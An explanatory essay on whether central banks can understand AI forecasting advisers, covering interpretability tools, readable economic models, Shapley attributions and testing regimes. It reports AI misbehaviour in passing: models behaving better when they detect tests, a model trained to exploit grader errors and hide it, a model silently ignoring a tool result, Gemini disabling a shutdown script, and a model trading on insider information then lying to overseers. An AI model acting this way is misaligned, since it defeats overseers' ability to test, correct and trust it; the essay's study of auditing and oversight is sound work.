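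The results for features were weaker. A sparse autoencoder found some that responded strongly to particular names, but removing one cut the model's preference for the right name by only 0.7 points, from a typical margin of 3.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still right 98 per cent of the time. The features most specific to a name tended to have less effect on the answer, and when Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded but had much less effect. This is one researcher's work on a small, old model, but it is a reason not to assume that a clearly labelled feature explains a forecast.

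Interventions have also worked on much larger models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing safety tests, largely because it could recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. An authority that tests an adviser before adopting it would want to know if the adviser behaves better when it recognises a test.

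With a specialist's help, an operator could ask what the adviser would forecast if it had not registered a funding squeeze. The operator could understand the answer without knowing how networks work, though it would be about the adviser rather than the economy.

### Turning activations into words

Two recent methods use language models to describe activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which trains two copies of a language model. The first copy receives an activation from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a description captures an activation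 if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

Their score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score doesn't measure whether the text is readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early experiments the text became gibberish while the score improved. The researchers dealt with this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in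 the plain meaning.

The researchers also used the method to change the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse and cheese, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

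In a case closer to an adviser's work, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned 492 and then relied on its own figure, and a separate method based on sparse-autoencoder features supported this. A central bank would want to know if its adviser disregarded the data it was given without saying so, even when the adviser was right.

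Anthropic's summary reports a safety test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code. In 16 per cent of cases, the descriptions showed signs that the model had registered that it was being tested, though it never mentioned this. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users. The contrast between settings is more informative than the percentages themselves, because the researchers counted a case if any one of fifty sampled descriptions mentioned a test.

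In the hardest trial, an audit, AI agents had to find the motive behind a model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit known errors in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so. Without seeing the training data, agents that could read the descriptions succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. Earlier work had helped the agents by showing which layer to read, and descriptions from a later layer didn't reveal the motive.

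Activation oracles answer questions about a network's activations instead of writing open-ended descriptions of them. A person inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt and types a question in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this on about a million examples with known answers. The models learned to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and fill in the words before or after the activations.

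Researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier tool 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tasks. They did worse on facts about invented people that a model had learned in training. Given only a person's name, they identified details such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time in openly available models and 35 per cent in Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained version.

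An oracle is probably the tool that an operator without technical training could use most directly. The Czech National Bank's staff could ask it what a language model assumed about exchange rates, at least if the model ran on the bank's own server. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took the equivalent of 90 hours on one high-end chip, so the cost needn't deter a central bank.

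Natural language autoencoders need more computation, but they don't depend on someone asking the right question. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen chips, and each activation takes around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe. Both methods can produce false statements, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

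The two verbal methods suit advisers that are themselves language models, because the model that does the explaining is normally a version of the model under study. This seriously limits their use for economic advice, since a copy of a network trained only on economic data couldn't write a description. The established tools for such a network are probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions. Even those don't apply to a random forest like the Czech bank's, because it has no activations.

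### Can anyone understand a network by taking it apart?

Some AI safety researchers think much of this work is misguided. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that studying the parts won't explain the whole. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following molecules. The argument poses a particular problem for economic advice, because it implies that the operators would be trying to understand one complex system, the economy, through another, the network.

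Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation people can work with has to fit in about a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation can still cover the main patterns, but it will leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

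Skeptics also point to earlier methods and explanations that did poorly when tested further. Researchers found that a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network gave nearly the same pictures after they scrambled some of the network's layers. In another study, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different kinds in a new dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but their explanation weakened when the format of the task changed slightly.

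Operators need an explanation of one recommendation, not a summary of the whole model, so the argument about size is weaker than it looks. A single activation has thousands of numbers rather than trillions. A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time, so it can describe an unusual case when one arises. But its descriptions leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the missing part may include the unusual detail that matters in a crisis.

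The weather comparison also suggests that people can understand a complex system at a higher level, as meteorologists understand the weather in terms of fronts and pressure systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say can help researchers control a model as well as understand it. A probe reads such a pattern and steering changes one, so the disagreement is more about the level at which people should try to decode a network than about whether they can decode anything. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly argues that running a complex agent may be the quickest way to predict it in detail, but that coarser models could still make reliable predictions of limited scope.

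Google DeepMind's team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but experience led it to more modest aims. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The researchers expected probes built from the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them in a financial crisis. The team still rates sparse autoencoders highly for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers simpler methods when researchers know what they want to find. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", in the words of Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommended judging methods by whether they succeed at concrete tasks.

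Sometimes the simplest method, reading a model's written reasoning, is enough to explain its behavior. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions seemed to have confused it. Once the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Others in the field are more optimistic. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to the sceptics that the number of success stories was rising fast. Since then, natural language autoencoders have done well on the sort of concrete task that DeepMind's team asks for, in an audit where sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, this success gives no new reason to hope that people can understand networks part by part. The method makes the adviser easier to read by using a second network to describe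 the adviser's activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call that network a black box too, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence.

The hardest case for all these methods is a concept that people don't yet have. If an adviser anticipated crises from a pattern that no economist had named, nobody could fit a probe to it, and a verbal description would be limited to existing words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is hopeful about a similar problem in biology. AI has found patterns in DNA and proteins that people struggle to understand, and recent work suggests that interpretability can help. But a central bank can't test an unfamiliar warning sign of a crisis in a laboratory, as biologists can with a newly decoded pattern.

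## The case for models built to be understood

People don't need to decode an adviser they can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the general argument for choosing models that people can read. She objects to the usual practice of building a black box and attaching an explanation afterwards.

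A separate explanation of a model has to be wrong some of the time, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which those are. A readable model avoids this problem because users can read the model itself.

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin's readable alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On records from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could see if the court had miscounted the prior offences, and a judge could object to using sex as a factor.

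Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this standard. But Rudin's examples come from fields like criminal justice and healthcare, where researchers can compare two models on thousands of cases. A central bank that wants warnings of financial crises has too few past crises to prove which model is more accurate. Under Rudin's rule, it would have to use the interpretable model, even though it couldn't prove that this model works either.

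### How economists turned to structural models

Economists once had a version of this debate. In the 1960s and early 1970s, governments and central banks used large statistical models, some with hundreds of equations. Each equation linked a few quantities, such as consumer spending and income, and economists estimated it from past data. Anyone could read a single equation, but Lucas pointed out that the estimates could mislead about the effects of a new policy.

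From around 1980, economists developed structural models, which start from what people and firms want and the limits they face. Many central banks adopted them in the 2000s. A standard equation for inflation in such a model is

$$\pi_t = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \lambda\, m_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-\theta)(1-\beta\theta)}{\theta}.$$

Inflation this quarter, π, depends on the inflation that firms expect next quarter and on *m*, which is how far firms' costs, relative to their prices, are above normal. The weight on expected inflation, β, is close to 1. The weight on *m*, λ, depends on θ, the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter. If three quarters of firms do so, λ is about 0.08. If only half do, λ is 0.5, so the same rise in costs adds six times as much to inflation. An economist can check whether θ is realistic by looking at how often shops change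 their prices.

Models built to be understood help most when a forecast goes wrong. The European Central Bank (ECB) underestimated the inflation surge that followed the pandemic. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026) describes how the staff reran the projections with the actual energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The models still underestimated inflation, so errors in those inputs could not fully explain the forecast error.

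The staff traced the rest to two faults. The equations were linear, so they passed on a large energy shock in the same proportion as a small one. The staff had also estimated them mostly on years of low inflation, and firms and wages reacted more strongly during the surge. Firms change prices more often when inflation is high, so θ in the equation above falls. In the linear model, a 10 per cent rise in energy and food prices raises other consumer prices by 0.09 per cent. In a newer, non-linear model, it raises them by between 0.12 and 0.22 per cent, depending on the state of the economy. A board member can follow that correction and ask which end of the range applies today.

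But the staff made this diagnosis after the surge. Anyone could have read and questioned the assumption that large shocks work like small ones, yet the bank did not correct it in time. Being able to read the model only made it easier to repair afterwards.

A structural model can also use a neural network and stay readable. After writing down the model's equations, economists have to work out what households and firms would do in every situation, which is difficult when the model is large. In *Sequential solution for DSGE models with deep neural networks*, Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel train a network to approximate those decisions. Nobody can read the network, but economists can put its answers back into the equations and measure how far apart the two sides are. The assumptions about behaviour remain in the equations, where people can dispute them.

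### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Other economists keep a flexible network as the forecasting model and design it so that they can divide its output into recognisable parts. They often use Shapley values for this. If *N* is the set of all *n* inputs and *v*(*S*) is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in *S*, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

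The bracket is the change in the forecast from adding input *i* to the inputs already included, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*.

Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.0 per cent when it has data on neither energy prices nor wages. It forecasts 3.0 with energy prices alone, 2.5 with wages alone and 4.5 with both. There are only two possible orders:

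| Order | Energy prices add | Wages add |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices first | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wages first | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The two values add up to 2.5, exactly the rise from 2.0 to 4.5. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) lists this exact accounting among the method's main attractions for economists, because it leaves nothing unexplained.

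However, the Shapley values don't show that energy prices and wages have an extra effect when both are present, which a board would want to know. On their own, energy prices add 1.0 and wages add 0.5. Together they add 2.5, and the Shapley formula splits the extra 1.0 equally between them. A model in which energy prices always add 1.5 and wages always add 1.0 would have the same Shapley values.

Now suppose energy prices return to normal. The first model's forecast falls from 4.5 to 2.5, but the second model's falls only to 3.0. An operator who had seen only the Shapley values would probably expect 3.0 from both, which is half a point too high for the first model. So an exact breakdown of one forecast doesn't ensure that anyone can predict the next one, and mathematicians have proved more general limits of this kind. Reporting the interaction separately would help here, but with many inputs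 there are too many interactions to list.

Attribution also describes how a model uses its inputs rather than what a policy would cause, as in the example of truck traffic and growth. García-García and colleagues add that when inputs move together, as inflation and interest rates do, attribution can give one of them credit that belongs to the other.

Causal Shapley values are meant to fix this. If a tax cut raises people's income and they then spend more, the ordinary method may give most of the credit to income, while the causal version traces it back to the tax cut. But someone first has to supply or discover a diagram of what causes what, which is much of the work of building a structural model.

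### Deep-π*, a network that reports its drivers

An ECB working paper applies these ideas to trend inflation, the part of inflation that is likely to last. In the standard model, the trend each month is last month's trend plus a random shock, so the model can show that the trend has risen but not why. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, replaces the random shock with something people can trace. In simplified form,

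$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + f(x_t),$$

where τ is the trend and *x* is a set of 122 monthly indicators of the US economy, covering jobs, output, housing, credit, interest rates, prices and financial markets. The function *f* is a set of neural networks, and Shapley values divide each movement of the trend among groups of indicators. Grouping makes the sums manageable. The full formula for 122 separate inputs involves 2¹²² combinations, a number with 37 digits, but seven groups have only 128.

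The model produces two trends, depending on how Montes-Galdón trains it. The current trend estimates how much of today's inflation will last. For the forward-looking trend, Montes-Galdón trains the model to forecast the coming year's inflation, which matters more to a board because interest rates take time to work. After the pandemic, the trends rose to between 6.7 and 7.5 per cent, the highest since 1981. The forward-looking trend peaked first, in March 2021. The current trend peaked eight to twelve months later, and inflation itself kept climbing for more than a year.

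The labour market accounted for 41 to 52 per cent of the current trend's rise between January 2019 and its peak. The forward-looking trend rose because of real activity, employment, and money and credit. The trends rose by 4.9 to 5.6 percentage points, of which prices, including energy and commodities, accounted for no more than 0.7 points. This is informative because many people at the time blamed energy and supply shortages for the surge. But the result concerns the persistent part of inflation, so it doesn't show that expensive energy had little effect on household bills.

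To test whether the model would have been useful at the time, Montes-Galdón retrained it for every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the standard trend model and of a random walk, which forecasts no change. But they were only about as accurate as those of an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own past. The 122 indicators therefore provided an explanation without clearly improving the central forecast, although the forward-looking trend gave the best estimate of the range of likely outcomes.

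The model did well as inflation rose. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.0 per cent over the next year, the model's forward-looking trend was close to 4, and the outcome was 7.3. The professionals did better as inflation fell. The model had learned from 2021 that inflation rises after the labour market tightens, but this link was weaker in 2022. An operator who saw that employment was a main driver could at least have asked whether the link still held. The evidence is limited because the three years of monthly forecasts cover a single surge in inflation.

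Montes-Galdón built Deep-π* in two designs, which give different explanations of what drove the forward-looking trend. One attributes it mainly to the recovery in activity and jobs, the other to the surge in money and credit in 2020. Montes-Galdón reasonably treats the difference as a sign of uncertainty about the model, but a board would still have two explanations. At the Czech National Bank, Michl complained that the structural model underplayed money. If a board were split over how much money matters, each side could cite a version of Deep-π* in its support.

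Rudin would probably also object that the networks inside *f* are still black boxes with explanations attached. *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) builds more of the explanation into the network. The final layer has separate components for expected inflation and for the output gap, which is how far the economy is running above or below its normal capacity. Since the network makes its inflation forecast from these components, an operator can read them directly instead of estimating their influence afterwards. The labels still need checking. An operator can compare the first component with surveys of what people expect, but nobody can observe the output gap to check the second.

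### Simulating an economy agent by agent

An agent-based model simulates many households, firms and banks, each of which follows rules that the modeller has written. For example, a firm might raise production by 2 per cent if it sold out last quarter. The modeller doesn't need to write an equation for GDP, because GDP is the sum of what the simulated firms produce.

For a long time agent-based models could imitate the general patterns of an economy but couldn't forecast a particular one. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a simulation of Austria with millions of agents, built from national accounts, census records and business data. Its forecasts were competitive with those of standard statistical and structural models. In 2024 Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues added features such as a housing market and fitted their version to the 38 OECD countries (*Forecasting Macroeconomic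 Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*). It forecast better there than both the earlier model and a simple autoregression.

Central banks have other reasons to be interested. *Agent based modeling at central banks* points out that these models can show how a policy affects different parts of the economy and can include the details of real policies. Andrew Haldane supported the approach, and so did Jean-Claude Trichet when he was president of the ECB.

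But readable rules don't necessarily make the overall result readable. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors. The first withdraws her money whatever happens, the second withdraws once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the hundredth, who waits for 99. The first withdrawal sets off the second, which sets off the third, until everyone has withdrawn. But if only the second depositor's rule changes, so that he waits for two withdrawals instead of one, nobody follows the first. In the 1970s, the sociologist Mark Granovetter applied the same reasoning to riots.

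The depositors in the two cases are almost identical, and their rules are easy to understand. But an operator who knew only the typical depositor's rule could not have predicted which bank would fail. A careful person could work it out for 100 depositors, but with millions of agents following dozens of rules, the only practical way to find out is to run the simulation.

The operator still has an advantage over someone with an opaque network. The simulation keeps a record in familiar terms, so the staff can find where the run stopped and see that it depended on one person. They would learn from this that the result is fragile, which may be more useful than the forecast itself. They can also change a rule and rerun the simulation. However, real depositors' thresholds are unknown. The staff can spot a rule that looks wrong, but not one that is off by a single withdrawal, and an error that small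 reverses the outcome.

Ordinary forecasts may be less sensitive to the number of simulated agents. In tests on Austria and Italy with pre-pandemic data, changing that number made no difference to forecast accuracy. Operators might therefore be able to study a much smaller version of the model, at least for normal times.

### AI agents that run explicit models

An AI adviser can write and run an economic model that people can read, much as a research assistant would, rather than being the model itself. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, already do this kind of work. They are unrelated to the simulated agents in the Austrian model.

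The Bank for International Settlements published a framework for such work, the "MAcroeconometric Research Companion" (MaRCo), in November 2026. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) gives a standard coding agent plain-text files that set out the workflow, a verified dictionary of standard economic models, and a tested library of reference material to read.

With this arrangement, an operator can read the instructions, compare the agent's model with the dictionary entry, inspect the agent's code and have a colleague rerun it without any AI. If the result is a forecast of 3 per cent inflation, the calculation behind it is in the code rather than in billions of parameters, so faithfulness is much less of a problem.

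The operator can't see why the agent chose that model. Suppose a board asks how much a rate rise would reduce inflation. The dictionary may contain several respectable models that give different answers, and the agent must also decide which years of data to use and how to treat the pandemic. It can write a paragraph justifying each choice, but the paragraph has the same weakness as any language model's account of itself. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports that coding agents tested at the World Bank scored 77 to 81 per cent on the assessment used to hire research assistants, but that their code was complex and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear.

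Agents also make it easy to try many models and report only one. If a researcher tests 20 irrelevant indicators and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking important by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An agent could run hundreds of such tests in an afternoon. The final script would look sensible, and the operator would not know how many other models the agent had tried.

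Errors in the code itself are a smaller problem, but they persist. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave six language models 40 tasks. The models succeeded 84 per cent of the time when they could only write code, and 97 per cent when they could also run and revise it. Running and revising the code removed almost all the failures in which the script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong number.

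Explicit code at least gives other people, and other AI systems, something to check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations in 4,452 published sets of economists' data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but no team of people could have checked so many articles by hand. Rerunning code doesn't find every mistake, though. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles that found substantive coding errors in 26 of them, even though 85 per cent of the articles were reproducible.

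A bank can reduce the problem of hidden choices by making the choices itself. Its economists could pick four models before the agent starts, require it to run all four, and have the system log every version the agent tries. The board would then see where the models disagree. The World Bank team's automated code reviewer similarly leaves decisions such as the choice of model to the researcher, though it can fix mechanical errors once the researcher approves.

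### Do understandable models predict worse?

The usual objection is that making a model readable makes it less accurate. An economy may depend on thousands of influences that combine in ways no short set of equations can capture. If an opaque model forecasts a recession that the readable one misses, the clarity of the readable model's equations won't help the people who lose their jobs.

Rudin, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. People who understand a model can find its faults and make it more accurate. Rudin also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

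That argument is plausible for economic data series, which are short and noisy. But if many models fit equally well, several simple ones may fit too, and they may imply different causes, as the two designs of Deep-π* do. A bank could then find a readable model that forecasts as well as any black box and still have little reason to believe its account of the causes.

Economists have a way to measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a score called completeness,

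$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{best}}},$$

which compares the model with a naive guess and with the best prediction anyone could make from the same inputs. If the naive guess has an error of 10, the economic model 4 and the best possible prediction 2, the economic model achieves 6 of the 8 points of possible improvement, so its completeness is 0.75.

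Researchers usually estimate the best possible error with a flexible machine-learning model. By this measure, short economic models are nearly complete when they predict how people value simple lotteries, or how often people cooperate on average in a repeated game. But machine learning beats the classic models at predicting the outcomes of bargaining and people's future jobs and wages. All of these are micro-level problems with plenty of data. With only a few decades of national statistics, the flexible model's error may be far above the best possible, and an economic model that matched it would look more complete than it is.

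For whole economies, how well simple models compare with flexible ones depends on the period. According to *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, simple models that summarise many indicators in a few common factors compete closely with machine learning when the economy is calm. In turbulent periods, flexible models tend to do better because they can pick up thresholds and combinations that linear models miss. With short samples and persistent shocks, though, this advantage can shrink to almost nothing. In line with these mixed results, the Czech National Bank's random forest matched the economists on GDP but didn't beat them.

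The strongest evidence for opaque models comes from the inflation surge. The Bank for International Settlements' forecasting tool, *BISTRO*, uses the same kind of network as a language model. It did well against traditional statistical methods and anticipated that the 2021 rise in inflation would persist. The ECB's readable models fell short even when staff gave them the right energy prices. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues say the tool's main advantage is that economists don't have to adapt it to each new task.

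Yet the ECB's models failed partly because they were linear, and readable models can be nonlinear. Once economists knew that large shocks pass through more strongly, particularly when inflation is already high, they could put that into an equation. Liang recommends studying where a black-box machine learning model beats an economic model to work out what the economic model lacks. A central bank could run an opaque forecaster alongside its structural model and investigate every persistent gap between them.

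This will work only if the opaque model's advantage comes from something people can write down. If it came from hundreds of small interactions that changed from year to year, the economists might never find a readable equivalent. Rudin's rule would then allow the bank to use the black box if the bank could prove that no readable model was nearly as accurate. The bank would have a more accurate forecast, but its board would be no better at recognising when that forecast was wrong.

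## The case for testing the adviser instead of explaining it

If a central bank can't understand how its best forecasting model works, it could stop trying and measure how the model behaves instead. Doctors often judge drugs this way, by their results in patients. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

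Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the plausible theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Patients would have done better if their surgeons had been guided by trial results, even without a theory to explain them.

Several writers on medical AI have concluded that putting readability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. That gives designers a reason to build the readable one, since an accurate tool doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But this argument depends on doctors' habits, which a long enough run of good results might change. A harder problem for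 economic advice is that there may be no way to run the equivalent of a clinical trial.

### Why Danielsson gave up on explanations

In June 2024, Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that the AI engines authorities rely on must be able to explain their conclusions and say how accurate they are. By December 2025, Danielsson was telling bank supervisors that black-box AI was inevitable and that they should "redirect efforts" instead of asking for the impossible. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson calls the demand for explainable models a concern from before AI.

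Danielsson, who calls after-the-fact explanations partial and often misleading, also argued in December that asking why a model made a decision years ago is probably hopeless, and that forcing firms to open their models would make the firms less competitive and give attackers more information to exploit.

These two reasons mostly apply to AI run by private firms. A central bank that runs its own adviser can keep a copy of every version, log the inputs and rerun an old forecast exactly. It can also let its staff examine the activations without disclosing the data to anyone else. Misleading explanations are a problem with any adviser, but a partial explanation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate.

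Danielsson's case is better as an argument about priorities. An authority has few people who understand AI, and they could spend their time measuring the adviser's errors instead of trying to explain it. A plausible but false explanation may also leave a board more confident in bad advice than no explanation would.

### What authorities would do instead

Authorities could start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Danielsson and Uthemann complain that authorities are often reluctant to consistently measure and report the accuracy of their own data-based work. A benchmark would test the adviser, the staff economists and a simple formula on the same questions.

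The test should include conditions that differ from the training data. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) recommends training a transparent model and a complex one on the same data, then comparing them on data from changed conditions. A central bank could train both on the years up to 2019 and test them on 2021 and 2022, when inflation surged. If the complex model predicted better only in calm years, the bank would have little reason to accept its opacity. Better predictions during the surge as well would be evidence in its favour, though from only one surge.

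Danielsson also wants authorities to have AI systems that can query the AI systems of private firms. An authority's system could ask the firms' systems how they would respond to a shock, add up the answers and ask again, without seeing any firm's data or parameters (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*).

Suppose every $20 billion of bond sales lowers prices by another percentage point. The regulator asks the banks' systems what they would do if prices fell by 2 per cent, and together they would sell $20 billion. That would take the fall to 3 per cent, so the regulator asks about that, and total sales rise to $30 billion. The fall is now 3.5 per cent, at which the systems would sell no more. But if the initial fall is 3 per cent, the $30 billion of sales takes it to 4.5 per cent. At that point total sales would reach $100 billion,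 taking the fall to 8 per cent. The regulator has learned that a dangerous threshold lies between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent without needing an explanation of how the systems work.

A 2024 Bank of England exercise is a precedent with human participants. Firms could adjust their strategies as the simulated conditions changed (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025).

The method depends on the systems doing in a crisis what they say they would do. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. When the model received private information, it traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that private-sector AI will optimise against whatever the regulators ask for. A bank whose system gave calm answers in every drill would look safe and might get lighter supervision as a result.

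Another suggestion is to run several advisers from different vendors, trained on different data, but this helps less if they tend to miss the same crises. If each of three advisers misses 40 per cent of crises and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same crisis only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If instead a quarter of crises start somewhere that nobody collects data on, all three advisers will miss those. If each also independently misses a fifth of the rest, each still misses 40 per cent overall, but all three miss the same crisis almost 26 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth adviser would barely lower that figure.

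Danielsson and Uthemann give good reasons to expect different advisers to make the same mistakes. A handful of companies supply most of the leading AI models and most of the financial data. Agreement between advisers would therefore be less reassuring than it looked. Disagreement would still be a useful warning that at least one is wrong, even though it wouldn't show which.

They also propose that central banks decide some interventions in advance. They expect that when AI manages banks' cash, crises that once took days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours, too fast for a committee to meet. A central bank could promise to lend automatically once a market indicator passed a set level. If trading systems expected the bank to step in after a 5 per cent fall, they would have no reason to adopt strategies that pay only if prices fall further.

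Firms may take more risk if they expect help, and traders may try to push prices to the trigger. The bank can limit this by demanding good collateral and lending less than it is worth, say $90 against $100 of bonds. People can read this substitute, unlike the others. The board chooses the rule in calm conditions and can publish it and defend it later. But Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a version in which the central bank's AI tests possible interventions during the crisis and carries out the best one, perhaps without human approval. The board would then be relying on an opaque system in a crisis, which is when Danielsson and Uthemann say AI is least reliable.

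### Less explanation in return for safeguards

The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works with financial supervisors, takes a position between Danielsson's and the usual demand for explanations. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) accept in *Managing explanations* that explanations can misdescribe a model and change drastically after a small change in its inputs. They still want banks and insurers to use explanations, preferably several kinds at once.

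They point out that current rules require the best explanations for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors apply the strictest requirements to the riskiest models, and a model counts as risky partly because it is hard to explain. The problem is worse for models bought from outside vendors. In a British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. Rules in the United Arab Emirates require a bank to treat a vendor's model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. American guidance lets the bank rely more on benchmarks and on tests of how the output changes with the inputs.

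Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest first requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in very different scenarios. An authority could then relax the explanation requirement for a model that narrowly misses it but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, have people oversee it and be ready to withdraw it quickly. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions.

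Danielsson doubts that firms can simply switch off AI once they depend on it, because stopping it might cause more disruption than letting it run. Switching off an adviser is easier if the bank's economists still make their own forecast.

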